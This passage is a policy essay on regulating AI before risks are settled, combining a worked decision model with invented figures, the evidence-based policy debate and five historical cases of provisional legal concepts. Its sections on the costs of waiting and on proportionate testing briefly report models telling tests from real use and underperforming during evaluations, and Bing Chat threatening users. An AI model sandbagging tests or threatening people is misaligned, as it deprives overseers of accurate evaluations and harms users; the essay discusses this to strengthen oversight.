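Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite Collingridge's dilemma but rarely engage with his proposals for dealing with it. He wanted governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct, keep several technical options open and manage how entrenched a technology becomes. He argued that many small units leave more room to change course than a few very large ones. AI is developing in the opposite direction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,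 2026), a few general-purpose models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education.

### A small decision model

Suppose a legislature has a provisional definition of a dangerous kind of AI system. It can impose a rule now, or wait for evidence on whether the systems that fit the definition are really dangerous. The table gives two sets of invented figures, with money in millions of euros.

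| Symbol | Meaning | Fast evidence | Slow evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the provisional concept picks out a real danger | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| H | Yearly harm without a rule, less the cost of complying with one | 100 | 100 |
| M | Yearly cost of a misdirected rule | 30 | 30 |
| R | One-off cost of revising the rule later | 120 | 120 |
| T | Years until the evidence settles the question | 1 | 6 |

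If the legislature waits and the danger is real, people suffer the harm for T years. If it acts and the concept is wrong, companies bear the cost of a misdirected rule for T years, and then somebody has to pay for the revision. The expected costs are:

waiting = p × H × T

acting = (1 − p) × (M × T + R)

If the evidence arrives quickly (T = 1 year), waiting costs 0.4 × 100 × 1 = €40 million and acting costs 0.6 × (30 + 120) = €90 million, so the legislature should wait. If it arrives slowly (T = 6 years), waiting costs 0.4 × 100 × 6 = €240 million and acting costs 0.6 × (180 + 120) = €180 million, so the legislature should act. Only T differs between the two cases, and acting becomes cheaper than waiting when T exceeds about 3.3 years.

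The first result also reverses, so that the legislature should act despite the fast evidence, if p is above 0.6, H is above €225 million, or R is below about €37 million. Cutting M alone would not reverse it, because even if companies could comply with a misdirected rule for free, the expected cost of revising the rule would be €72 million.

The speed of learning matters here only because revising the law has a cost, R. If R were zero, both costs would grow in proportion to T, and the legislature would only need to compare p × H with (1 − p) × M. So the easier a law is to amend, the less it matters how soon the evidence will arrive. R is hard to estimate in advance, though, because companies, courts and other countries may build on an early definition.

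The formulas so far leave out the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that late control costs more. If the danger proved real and the industry had to rebuild its products to comply with a later rule, the legislature should add that expense to the cost of waiting. In the fast case, acting would be the better choice if the extra cost exceeded €125 million.

Harm may also grow over time. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when AI systems are tightly connected to other systems, the costs of delay often multiply, while the costs of early intervention often only add up. In the invented example with T at three years, waiting costs €120 million and acting early costs €126 million. If the yearly harm doubled each year, from €100 million to €200 million to €400 million, waiting would cost €280 million. But the same connections can spread a bad definition, as they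 spread the OECD's confusion about models, so the cost of acting early may multiply too.

Climate economists have a more developed version, in which a planner chooses how much to cut emissions before knowing how strongly the planet will warm. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the saving from waiting as

α² ÷ 4θ × (Var_prior − Var_post),

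where α measures the damage from warming, θ the expense of cutting emissions, and the bracket how much the new information narrows the uncertainty. A large enough penalty for irreversible damage cancels this saving. The same work reports that for realistic climate figures the penalty usually wins, which supports an early carbon tax. Climate scientists can estimate such quantities from physical measurements, and nobody has comparable estimates for AI.

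### Learning by waiting or by doing

The model assumes that evidence arrives at the same speed whatever the legislature does. Economists disagree about this. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and concludes that it should adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in that productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

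In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that people learn about harms from real use. Delay then postpones both AI's benefits and knowledge of its harms, so he generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. His examples include misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers, according to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*.

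Gans's assumption is reasonable for a chatbot in schools, because a head teacher can withdraw it after a bad term. It doesn't suit biological weapons, because no one would accept an attack as a way of learning whether a model helps attackers. A legislature should therefore ask which kind of harm its provisional concept covers before deciding that it will learn more from allowing use than from waiting.

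*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator, may care too little about harm to others, and can't undo an expansion. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. If a company goes slower than the cap, society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy partway through.

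This is attractive when concepts are unsettled because the regulator can act without deciding whether the technology is dangerous. But someone still has to measure how far the technology has expanded. Koh and Sanguanmoo represent this with a single number, which could stand for development or deployment. A regulator who used training compute as that number would face all the difficulties of the EU's threshold.

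### Evidence on the costs of acting

The best-known figures for compliance costs come from a 2021 dispute over the draft AI Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, wrote that a small business might pay up to €400,000 to make one high-risk product comply. CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute behind the EU's official cost estimate, replied that this was too high. It had estimated that a new quality management system (the documented procedures a company uses to control how it makes its products) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and another €71,400 a year to maintain.

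The top of CEPS's range plus one year's maintenance comes to €401,400, so both sides were probably using much the same numbers. They disagreed about which companies would pay the full amount. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), a company that already has a quality management system pays less, and Commission staff left the cost out of their assessment because they thought most AI companies had one. Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's study, said the debate depended on what fraction of systems would count as high-risk.

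The cost of acting on a concept therefore depends partly on what the concept turns out to mean. The total cost would vary by a factor of three across the 18 to 58 percent range that appliedAI's early classification left open.

Even a reliable total would overstate M. A misdirected rule wastes the money of companies it should have left alone, and it may also stop some of them from selling useful products. But the total would also include what makers of dangerous products spend on making them safer, which isn't wasted in the same way. The estimates are also forecasts, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules and researchers can't yet observe what companies spend to comply.

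### Evidence on the costs of waiting

Harms have occurred without AI-specific rules. Bengio and colleagues describe people using AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, and criminal groups using it in cyberattacks. They consider it well documented that AI-generated scams and abuse occur, but find that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. A legislature therefore knows that H is above zero for these harms but can't estimate it reliably.

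H also depends on the rule, since it counts only the harm that the rule would prevent. A duty to evaluate the largest models would do little to stop a fraudster using a small one. People who argue for a rule by listing everything that has gone wrong with AI overstate what that rule would achieve.

Waiting reveals even less when the possible disaster is rare. Suppose a danger, if real, would create a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster costing €100 billion. The expected harm is €100 million a year, the same as in the table, but there would be a 99 percent chance of a decade without a disaster. A legislature that began with p at 0.4 should therefore lower it only to about 0.398 after ten quiet years. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the point with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times successfully before it exploded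 in 1986.

Waiting for studies is also a problem because a new model can arrive before the results do, as happened with the biology trial that Anthropic supported. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research pace was four days old when the company described a new model. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a study may also understate what a model can do.

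Findings about an old model may still partly apply to its successors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) represents the fraction of their value that remains as e^(−d × ΔF), where ΔF is the rise in capability and d measures how badly the knowledge carries over. With d = ln 2, half the value remains after a one-unit gain in capability and a quarter after two. The formula supports postponing safety research only if stronger models make the research more productive and knowledge gained earlier would have lost value. No one has measured d, which would require repeating the same evaluation on several generations of models.

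Legislation adds further delay. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than six years before its high-risk rules will apply. A government that waits for conclusive evidence before it starts drafting adds the drafting time to T. A government that starts early can still revise the rules with little disruption if the evidence arrives before companies have to comply. EU legislators, for example, rewrote the definition of "safety component" before the high-risk duties began.

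### The argument over evidence-based policy

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but it emphasizes the harm people suffer while policymakers wait more than the difficulty of regaining control. Their review makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open how much evidence policymakers need before acting.

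In 2024, Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. To work towards this, they proposed a list of risks, research on how much AI adds to each one, a list of possible measures, and a plan matching measures to circumstances.

Casper and colleagues objected in February 2025 that these milestones were too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had reached them. They also thought the available evidence was biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues pointed out that five of the article's seventeen authors had for-profit industry ties that it did not disclose. The complaint is fair, but it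 doesn't show that the article's argument was wrong.

The main contribution of Casper and colleagues is to distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, as a ban on an ingredient limits food companies. Process regulation limits how they do it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less.

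One count covered fifteen process measures, including registering models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and documenting security. It found that the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. California has since added incident reporting through SB 53.

Bommasani returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025 with a larger group. They acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction, and wrote that policymakers should not remain idle. They recommended testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for independent researchers, which is close to much of Casper's list. The two groups still differ, mostly over what should trigger reporting requirements. Bommasani's group warned against relying entirely on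 training compute, while Casper and colleagues defended compute thresholds for this purpose, arguing that a mistake would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork.

### How reporting duties change the answer

In the slow case, acting cost €180 million and waiting cost €240 million. Suppose the legislature instead requires reports that cost companies €5 million a year and produce the evidence in two years instead of six, and imposes no other rule until then. The expected cost is 2 × 5 for the reports plus 0.4 × 100 × 2 for the harm, or €90 million, half the cost of acting at once. Imposing the full rule along with the reports would cost €118 million. A reporting duty can therefore justify delaying a stricter rule that would otherwise be worth imposing immediately.

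The reporting duty gives the legislature this option because legislators don't have to settle the disputed concept before imposing it. An official can require reports on both the length of the tasks a model completes and how often a person can override it, and decide later which kind of autonomy matters for safety. The official still has to define who must report and what counts as an incident, but an imprecise definition does less harm in a reporting duty than in a ban.

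Voluntary disclosure is a weak substitute for a duty to document risks. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, and according to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A duty to document removes some of the advantage companies get from staying ignorant.

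Developers may find fifteen such duties burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. This is less reassuring for a smaller company that has promised nothing. Another objection is that reports will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because people found the information persuasive. That is a good answer when the reports are accurate, but officials could misread an alarming number that lacks context.

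It is unclear whether reports speed up learning as much as the invented figures assume. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers from around the world agree, expects reporting infrastructure to greatly assist research. Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess how the new transparency laws would affect risks. If the reports shortened the wait only from six years to five and a half, the total would be €247.5 million, slightly more than the total for waiting without them.

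### How much testing is proportionate

Testing can cost far more than filing a report, and the EU must justify what it demands. Under the EU principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its aim, no more restrictive than an equally effective alternative, and not clearly more burdensome than it is worth. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science* in February, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to the tests that providers of the most advanced models must run. They argue that earlier work on evidence-based policy had not addressed how much evaluation a regulator can legally justify. Several of them work for the European Commission but wrote in a personal capacity, according to the Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

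They judge a test's suitability by whether it is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A test is necessary if no other test gives the regulator as much information with less burden, which includes both cost and intrusion on the company's business. The regulator then has to choose among the remaining tests, which range from cheap and crude to expensive and informative.

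One example is a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The cheapest of three tests for this risk, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is probably not dangerous in this way, but success is only weak evidence of danger. A regulator could start with this test and require more realistic ones, BountyBench or CyberGym, only if the first results or other signs suggest higher risk. The precautionary principle, which binds EU administrators, favours continuing to test until the regulator is adequately confident.

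This would keep costs down for most models, but it relies on the cheap test to decide which models can skip the expensive ones. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models underperformed during evaluations. A model that underperformed on HonestCyberEval would never reach the expensive tests. Regulators could reduce this risk by giving those tests to a random sample of models that score low on the cheap one.

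Mougan and colleagues don't say how much burden a given amount of information justifies. They call this an open research problem and accept that the final choice requires a value judgement. The decision model provides one way to put a figure on it. In the slow case, each year of waiting causes an expected €40 million in harm, so if the legislature was going to wait anyway, a set of tests that brought the answer a year sooner would be worth up to €40 million.

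### What data would settle the question

The EU's postponement gives researchers a chance to measure M. Lenders can largely avoid the high-risk rules for credit scores they introduce before the rules start, but must comply for later ones. Researchers could compare what lenders spend on the two groups, how many products they abandon and how often applicants successfully challenge a refusal. The rate of successful challenges would also help with estimating H. Lenders will choose when to launch, so the groups won't be perfectly comparable, but the comparison would still be better than forecasts from 2021.

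For common harms such as fraud, governments would need incident counts that use the same definitions across countries, and figures for how much people use AI. Without the usage figures, a rise in reported scams could mean that AI had become more dangerous or just more popular. Evaluators could help estimate T by publishing each study's start and end dates, and by repeating a sample of tests on the next model to see whether the conclusions held.

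No feasible amount of such data will establish the yearly chance of a disaster that has never happened. Reports of near misses would help more, such as an attempted theft of model weights that a company stopped at the last stage. Near misses are likely to be more frequent than disasters, and they show which safeguards failed. Legislators will still have to choose p for these dangers partly by judgement, but could at least publish the figure they used.

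## Do provisional legal concepts get corrected? Five earlier cases

In the decision model, a legislature revises a wrong concept as soon as the evidence comes in. Real legislatures can take much longer. In the slow case, acting at once was €60 million cheaper than waiting. Each extra year that a misdirected rule stayed in force would add 0.6 × 30 = €18 million to the cost of acting, so the saving would be gone after about three years and four months.

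A legislature may be as slow to pass its first rule as to revise an old one, and each year of that delay adds €40 million to the cost of waiting. Slow revision therefore counts against acting early only if old concepts are much harder to change than new ones are to adopt. Laws on earlier technologies, including the aeroplane, the ventilator and the internet, provide evidence on whether they are.

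### Why laws fall out of step

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorts the legal problems that follow a new technology into four kinds. First, people may want a special law for the technology. Second, they may not know how existing rules apply to it. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), for example, made the word "mother" ambiguous, because one woman could give birth to another woman's genetic child. Third, an existing rule may cover too much or too little. Fourth, the reason for a rule may no longer hold.

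No legislator in 1800 could have prevented that ambiguity. Bennett Moses uses it to distinguish two ideas, both called "open texture". In Hart's version, which he illustrated with the ban on vehicles in a park, careful drafting can reduce the number of doubtful cases. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used the term first, thought some doubt would always remain because the world can produce things nobody had imagined.

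She therefore expects more from the institutions that maintain a law after it is enacted than from clever drafting. Expert agencies can update details faster than a legislature, judges can interpret old wording according to its purpose, and law reform bodies can watch for rules that no longer fit. In the cases below, all three have tried to correct a provisional concept, with very uneven results.

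### Airspace after the aeroplane

English and American judges long repeated a maxim that whoever owns land also owns everything above it, up to the heavens. The maxim became absurd once aeroplanes could fly over people's land. In 1926 Congress gave the public a right to fly through "navigable air space", the air above the minimum safe altitudes that an aviation agency set. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the agency claimed everything above 500 feet, the daytime minimum, for the public. It was unclear who owned the air below that.

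The Causby family raised chickens near an airport in Greensboro, North Carolina. From 1942, army and navy planes, including four-engined bombers, passed 67 feet above their house as they came in to land. About 150 chickens died after flying into the walls in fright, and the family gave up the business. The government argued that the flights were lawful because the aviation authority had approved the glide path.

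In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both the government's argument and the old maxim. It held, by five votes to two, that the upper air is a public highway, since otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose the operator to countless trespass suits. But a landowner keeps at least as much of the air as he can use in connection with the land. If government flights are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with that use, the government has taken property and must pay for it.

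The justices chose not to say where the landowner's air ends. They didn't need to, because 67 feet above a house was plainly too low. Justice Hugo Black dissented, partly because basing the answer on the Constitution would limit the adjustments Congress could make as air travel grew.

He turned out to be partly right. In 1958 Congress extended navigable airspace to include the air that planes need for take-off and landing, which replaced the definition the Court had applied. But the change did not remove a landowner's right to payment. Four years later, in *Griggs v. Allegheny County*, the Court still made a county pay a homeowner under the approach to its airport.

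The correction took 20 years from the first statute to the ruling and another 12 to the amendment. People living beside runways bore the losses until the courts shifted them to governments and airports. The lower court had put the Causbys' loss at $2,000. The justices left open how much of the air above their land landowners control, and this has mattered again since small drones became common, because drones mostly fly below 400 feet, where the question is still unsettled.

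### The genetically modified organism

The EU needed longer to correct its definition of a genetically modified organism (GMO). A 2001 directive covers any non-human organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Legislators exempted mutagenesis, an older technique that uses chemicals or radiation to alter genes at random, because of its long safety record.

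Scientists then developed gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which can change DNA at a chosen point without adding any from another species. Radiation can sometimes produce the same plant. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, argued that gene-edited plants were still GMOs, and in July 2018 the Court of Justice of the EU agreed. It limited the exemption to methods that breeders had used for a long time. Two plants with the same DNA could therefore fall under different rules, depending on how they were made.

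Bennett Moses recommends that judges interpret laws by their purpose, because this brings their rulings closer to what legislators would have written if they had foreseen the technology. The EU judges did consider the directive's purpose, which they took to be precaution, so they read the exemption narrowly. The court's adviser, Advocate General Michal Bobek, had concluded six months earlier that the exemption could cover newer techniques. Both readings were defensible, because legislators had wanted to protect the public from unfamiliar methods and also to leave ordinary plant breeding alone.

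The 2001 directive allowed the Commission to adapt several of its annexes to technical progress without a new law. But the annex that listed the exempt techniques was not one of them, so correcting the concept required the full legislative process.

The Commission proposed new rules in 2023. Parliament and the member states' governments adopted them on 17 June 2026, and they entered into force on 16 July, according to the European Commission. They will apply from 17 July 2028, almost exactly ten years after the judgment, and until then breeders must still follow the old GMO rules. The Council of the EU (2026) explains in the regulation's first recital that the new techniques emerged from progress since the 2001 directive.

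Osborne Clarke describes the change as a move from judging a plant by how breeders made it to judging it by its final genetic make-up. The *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* describes two categories. Category 1 plants are equivalent to natural or conventionally bred ones and are exempt from GMO law once an authority has verified that equivalence, while Category 2 plants remain subject to it. The new regime covers only plants made by targeted mutagenesis or by cisgenesis, which adds genes from plants that could have crossbred anyway.

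The old definition has hurt plant breeders and researchers most, because GMO authorisation is expensive and slow. It would have hurt them less if gene editing had turned out to be dangerous, because the narrow exemption would then have prevented harm. People who distrust gene editing now have a complaint too, because from July 2028 Category 1 plants will no longer have to meet the labelling rules for GMO food.

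Wang and colleagues used EU crop law as a warning against regulating AI by technique. The new regulation supports their argument, since legislators gave up a distinction based mainly on method. But the change is less complete than they might want, because a breeder must still use one of the approved methods before the plant's DNA is considered. Legislators who switch to regulating by results may therefore keep technique as an entry condition, much as Colorado's second AI law kept machine learning in its exception for spreadsheets.

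### A number everyone can count to

British legislators chose a different kind of provisional concept for research on human embryos. By 1978, when the first IVF baby was born, scientists could keep embryos in a laboratory. People disagreed about whether an embryo was a person, a piece of tissue or something in between. In 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Around day 15, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks the future axis of the body. An embryo rarely splits into twins after that, so some people see the streak's appearance as the beginning of an individual.

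Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. According to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates the field, research must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. Warnock said the committee had not chosen the number arbitrarily, but she acknowledged its practical appeal. "Everyone can count up to 14," she said, as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

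The limit is a measurable stand-in, like the AI Act's compute threshold. An inspector can check a laboratory's records without deciding when human life begins to matter. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that studies the ethics of biology and medicine, the limit also let people who disagreed about that question accept the same rule, and many other countries copied it.

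The 14-day limit restricted almost nobody in its early decades. *UK Scientists Advocate for Comprehensive Review of 14-Day Rule on Embryo Research*, in the International Business Times UK, notes that the limit was largely theoretical in 1990 because scientists could not keep embryos alive that long. It became a practical constraint only around 2016, when two research teams grew embryos for 12 to 13 days. A stand-in like this can therefore look successful for a quarter of a century simply because nobody has the technology to exceed it.

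In 2020 the regulator first spoke publicly about concrete proposals to reform the law, and it has since recommended extending the limit to 28 days. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports the extension, argues that the limit also discourages permitted work, because researchers avoid projects that even approach 14 days. The limit directly restricts researchers, and it may also harm patients if research in the extra two weeks would have revealed causes of miscarriage. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, opposes the change and accuses the regulator of ignoring overwhelming opposition to some of its other proposals on embryos.

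Parliament has not moved the limit in the 36 years since it was set. In a briefing for a parliamentary debate in June 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics described the limit as still in force and warned that failing to act could lead to missed discoveries and reactive decisions. The council has been reviewing the rule since early 2025 and has organised a citizens' summit to find out what the public thinks.

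British institutions corrected the definition of an embryo much faster than the number. The 1990 Act described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep without fertilising an egg, the High Court ruled in November 2001 that the Act did not cover human embryos made that way. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, interpreted the Act by its purpose and ruled that it had always covered cloned embryos. Parliament rewrote the definition in 2008 and let ministers extend it by regulation if scientific developments made this desirable.

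Stem-cell-based embryo models are now testing that revised definition. Scientists grow them without egg or sperm, and some closely resemble an embryo of about two weeks. A model has no fertilisation date to count from and can skip early stages, so its age in days is a poor guide to its development. Peter Thompson, chief executive of the HFEA, listed the models among the issues that had led the regulator to seek a more flexible law. Ministers could use their 2008 power to bring some of the models under the law, but that power does not let them change the 14-day limit.

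### Death after the ventilator

Before the ventilator, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then their heart stopped. The ventilator could keep the lungs and heart going after the brain had been destroyed. Doctors needed to know when they could switch it off, and transplant surgeons needed to know when they could remove organs. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating permanent coma as death. Doctors were to test for any response, movement, breathing or reflex, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

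States began to pass their own laws defining death in 1970, with different wording, so a person could be legally dead in one state and alive in another. Four organisations, including the American Medical Association and a presidential commission, developed a common text, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, as Bernat (2023) recounts in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*. Under the 1981 text, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have irreversibly stopped. Doctors must determine this by accepted medical standards. Most states adopted this wording or something close to it.

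The second half of the definition does not match what doctors test for. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, reports that about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control how much water the kidneys retain. On a literal reading, those patients haven't lost all functions of the entire brain. To match that reading, a law would have to require doctors to test for hormones from the hypothalamus and the pituitary gland, but according to Scientific American, no country requires this.

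In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, set up a committee to revise the Uniform Determination of Death Act. It invited more than 100 experts. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists the questions the committee faced, including what to do about the hypothalamus and whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". A loss of function is irreversible if nobody could restore the function, and permanent if the function won't return by itself and nobody will try to restore it.

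One draft would have replaced the whole-brain standard with three conditions doctors can check at the bedside: permanent coma, no spontaneous breathing and no brainstem reflexes. Two Catholic organisations, NCBC and USCCB (2023), objected that this amounted to partial brain death and asked the commission to keep the existing wording. Medical organisations and patient advocacy groups were deeply divided over how to revise the act, according to a survey reported by Medical Xpress (2023).

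The committee stopped work that autumn. In an email quoted by Heartland Daily News, a conservative outlet, its leaders wrote that they would keep hoping "mid-level principles" would emerge. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, who led the committee, confirmed in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024) that the effort was on hold. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a Hastings Center commentary on a history of the act, still described the effort as abandoned in late 2025.

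According to the commentary, agreement was easier in 1980 because experts then believed that the brain held the body's functions together, so a body without a working brain would soon fail. People who defined death as the loss of the mind and people who defined it as the end of a living organism could both accept brain death, because they expected the two to happen together. Later evidence showed that a body can survive for years after the diagnosis. Once the two definitions led to different conclusions, their supporters could no longer agree on the text.

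This exposes a weakness in the agreements Sunstein recommended, in which people accept a result without sharing a theory. Such an agreement can depend on an unstated factual belief. If that belief turns out to be wrong, the people who have to revise the text must argue about the theories they had avoided.

Medical practice has continued without a new statute. In October 2023, four American medical societies published joint guidance that lets doctors diagnose brain death even if the hypothalamus still works. Doctors could change their tests because the 1981 text refers to accepted medical standards, but they could not change its phrase about the entire brain. This mismatch burdens families who dispute a diagnosis and hospitals, which cannot be sure that a court would support them. If courts began to enforce the phrase literally, much of the burden would shift to people waiting for transplants.

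### Broadband's two categories

American regulators have had the opposite problem and revised a concept too often. Congress distinguished two kinds of service in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A telecommunications service carries information between points the user chooses, without changing its form or content. An information service lets users generate, store, retrieve or otherwise handle information. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can regulate the first heavily, as it regulates telephone companies, but has little power over the second.

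A broadband provider carries data unchanged and also gives customers the means to retrieve and use information. Bennett Moses had described this kind of problem, in which a new service combines features of older services that fall under different rules. The classification mattered because the FCC could impose net neutrality, a ban on blocking or slowing lawful websites, only if broadband was a telecommunications service.

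The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) treated broadband as an information service until 2015. It changed the classification that year under President Obama, changed it back under President Trump, and reversed itself again under President Biden in April 2024. Courts upheld the first two changes. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2005 that the FCC could also change its reading, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *No More Deference* (2025).

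In 2007, Bennett Moses praised *Chevron* because it let an agency restore certainty faster than courts could. The broadband case suggests she was right about speed, but the doctrine did not make any answer last. The FCC could answer quickly, and its next set of commissioners, whose majority usually changes with the presidency, could replace that answer just as quickly.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024. The following January, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) that broadband is an information service. The judges chose what they considered the best reading of the statute and wrote that they could now "end the FCC's vacillations". Public-interest groups did not ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling by the 8 August 2025 deadline, as Free Press announced in *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025).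 One of them, the Benton Institute, still expects to take the question to the Supreme Court in a future case, because two other appeals courts have ruled differently.

The Federal Communications Commission's *Delete, Delete, Delete; Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet* (2025) restored the earlier text the same day. The commission noted that this would burden no one because the 2024 rules had never taken effect. The same order removed several telephone rules that had remained in the regulations for about 25 years after another court nullified them.

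The reversals did less harm than their number suggests. According to an earlier opinion in the same case, broadband had been a telecommunications service for only three of 28 years. Providers still had to plan for two regimes and pay for repeated lawsuits, while customers could not count on net neutrality lasting beyond the next election. With each reversal, the burden shifted to the people who thought the new classification was wrong.

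The dispute has now moved to the states. The Congressional Research Service says the FCC probably can't override state rules on a service it has no power to regulate, and California, New York and Washington have their own net neutrality measures. California wants to keep enforcing its law while accepting $1.8 billion in federal broadband money, according to Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*. A cable industry group argues that the FCC can block state limits on broadband prices, as Law360 reports in *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*.

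### Which concepts got corrected

The table gives the main result for each concept as of December 2026.

| Concept | First statute or model law | Result so far | Time | Who bore the cost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of airspace | 1926 | Corrected: a court split it in 1946 and Congress moved the boundary in 1958 | 20 years to the ruling, 32 to the amendment | Landowners under flight paths |
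| Brain death | 1981 | Hardened: drafters stopped work in 2023, though practice changed | 45 years without a new text | Families and hospitals in disputed cases |
| 14-day limit | 1990 | Hardened: same number, but a wider definition of "embryo" | 36 years without a new limit | Researchers, and perhaps patients |
| Genetically modified organism | 2001 | Corrected: legislators split it in 2026 | 25 years to the new law, 27 until it applies | Plant breeders and researchers |
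| Broadband | 1996 | Swung: three reversals by the regulator, then a court ruling | 29 years to the ruling | Providers and customers in turn |

Both corrected concepts were split in two. The Supreme Court gave the upper air to the public and left the lower air with the landowner, so neither side lost everything. EU legislators freed one category of edited plants from GMO law and kept the other under it. The drafters of the death statute had less room to split their concept, because a hospital needs a single answer about each patient. A longer embryo limit would still be a single number, and opponents who think the current limit is already too long would gain nothing from a compromise at 28 days.

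The same solution may suit some disputes about AI. EU legislators could keep logistic regression inside the definition of an AI system but put regression-based credit scores in a class with lighter duties, which is close to what the European Central Bank asked for. This solution would work less well for a ban, because a product is either banned or not.

Whether a legal concept had organised defenders explains much of whether it was corrected, but not all of it. Hardly anyone wanted to own the air at 10,000 feet, while airlines and the military needed to cross it. Religious and advocacy groups cared deeply about the wording on death and embryos, and the benefits of changing it were spread thinly over future patients. The GMO definition also had committed defenders, yet it changed. Plant breeders had kept pressing for the change, and the Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws, had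 taken their side. Broadband had strong groups on both sides, and each could expect to win when its party held the presidency.

A single authority also helps only under certain conditions. The Uniform Law Commission can recommend wording but cannot make fifty state legislatures adopt it, and it stopped partly for fear that too few would. The British Parliament could quickly change the 14-day limit but has not. The FCC had all the authority it needed until 2024, and that authority also allowed it to reverse itself. A regulator is more likely to settle a concept if its decisions can survive a change of government.

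None of these laws seems to have required anyone to revisit the disputed concept itself by a fixed date, so the cases can't show whether a deadline would have helped. That question matters for the review clauses in newer AI laws. Several of the laws did allow some updating. The US aviation agency could set minimum altitudes, doctors could choose the tests for death, and the Commission could adapt some annexes of the GMO directive, but none of them could change the concept that caused the later dispute.

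The type of disagreement also matters. How low a plane may fly over a farm is mostly a question about a vague boundary, which a court can answer roughly and refine later. Edited crops raised a question about risk, on which new evidence could change minds. The arguments over death and embryos concern what makes a human life valuable, and the broadband argument concerns how far the state should control private networks. Better technical knowledge will not end a dispute in which people use a technical definition to fight over values. Engineers already understood how broadband works before the first reversal.

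### How far the comparison applies to AI

Critics of AI legislation use the history of technology to argue that legislators should leave new inventions to the common law, the general principles of contract, property and negligence that judges develop case by case. They say special statutes suppress experiments, protect established companies and go out of date. The GMO directive fits this account quite well.

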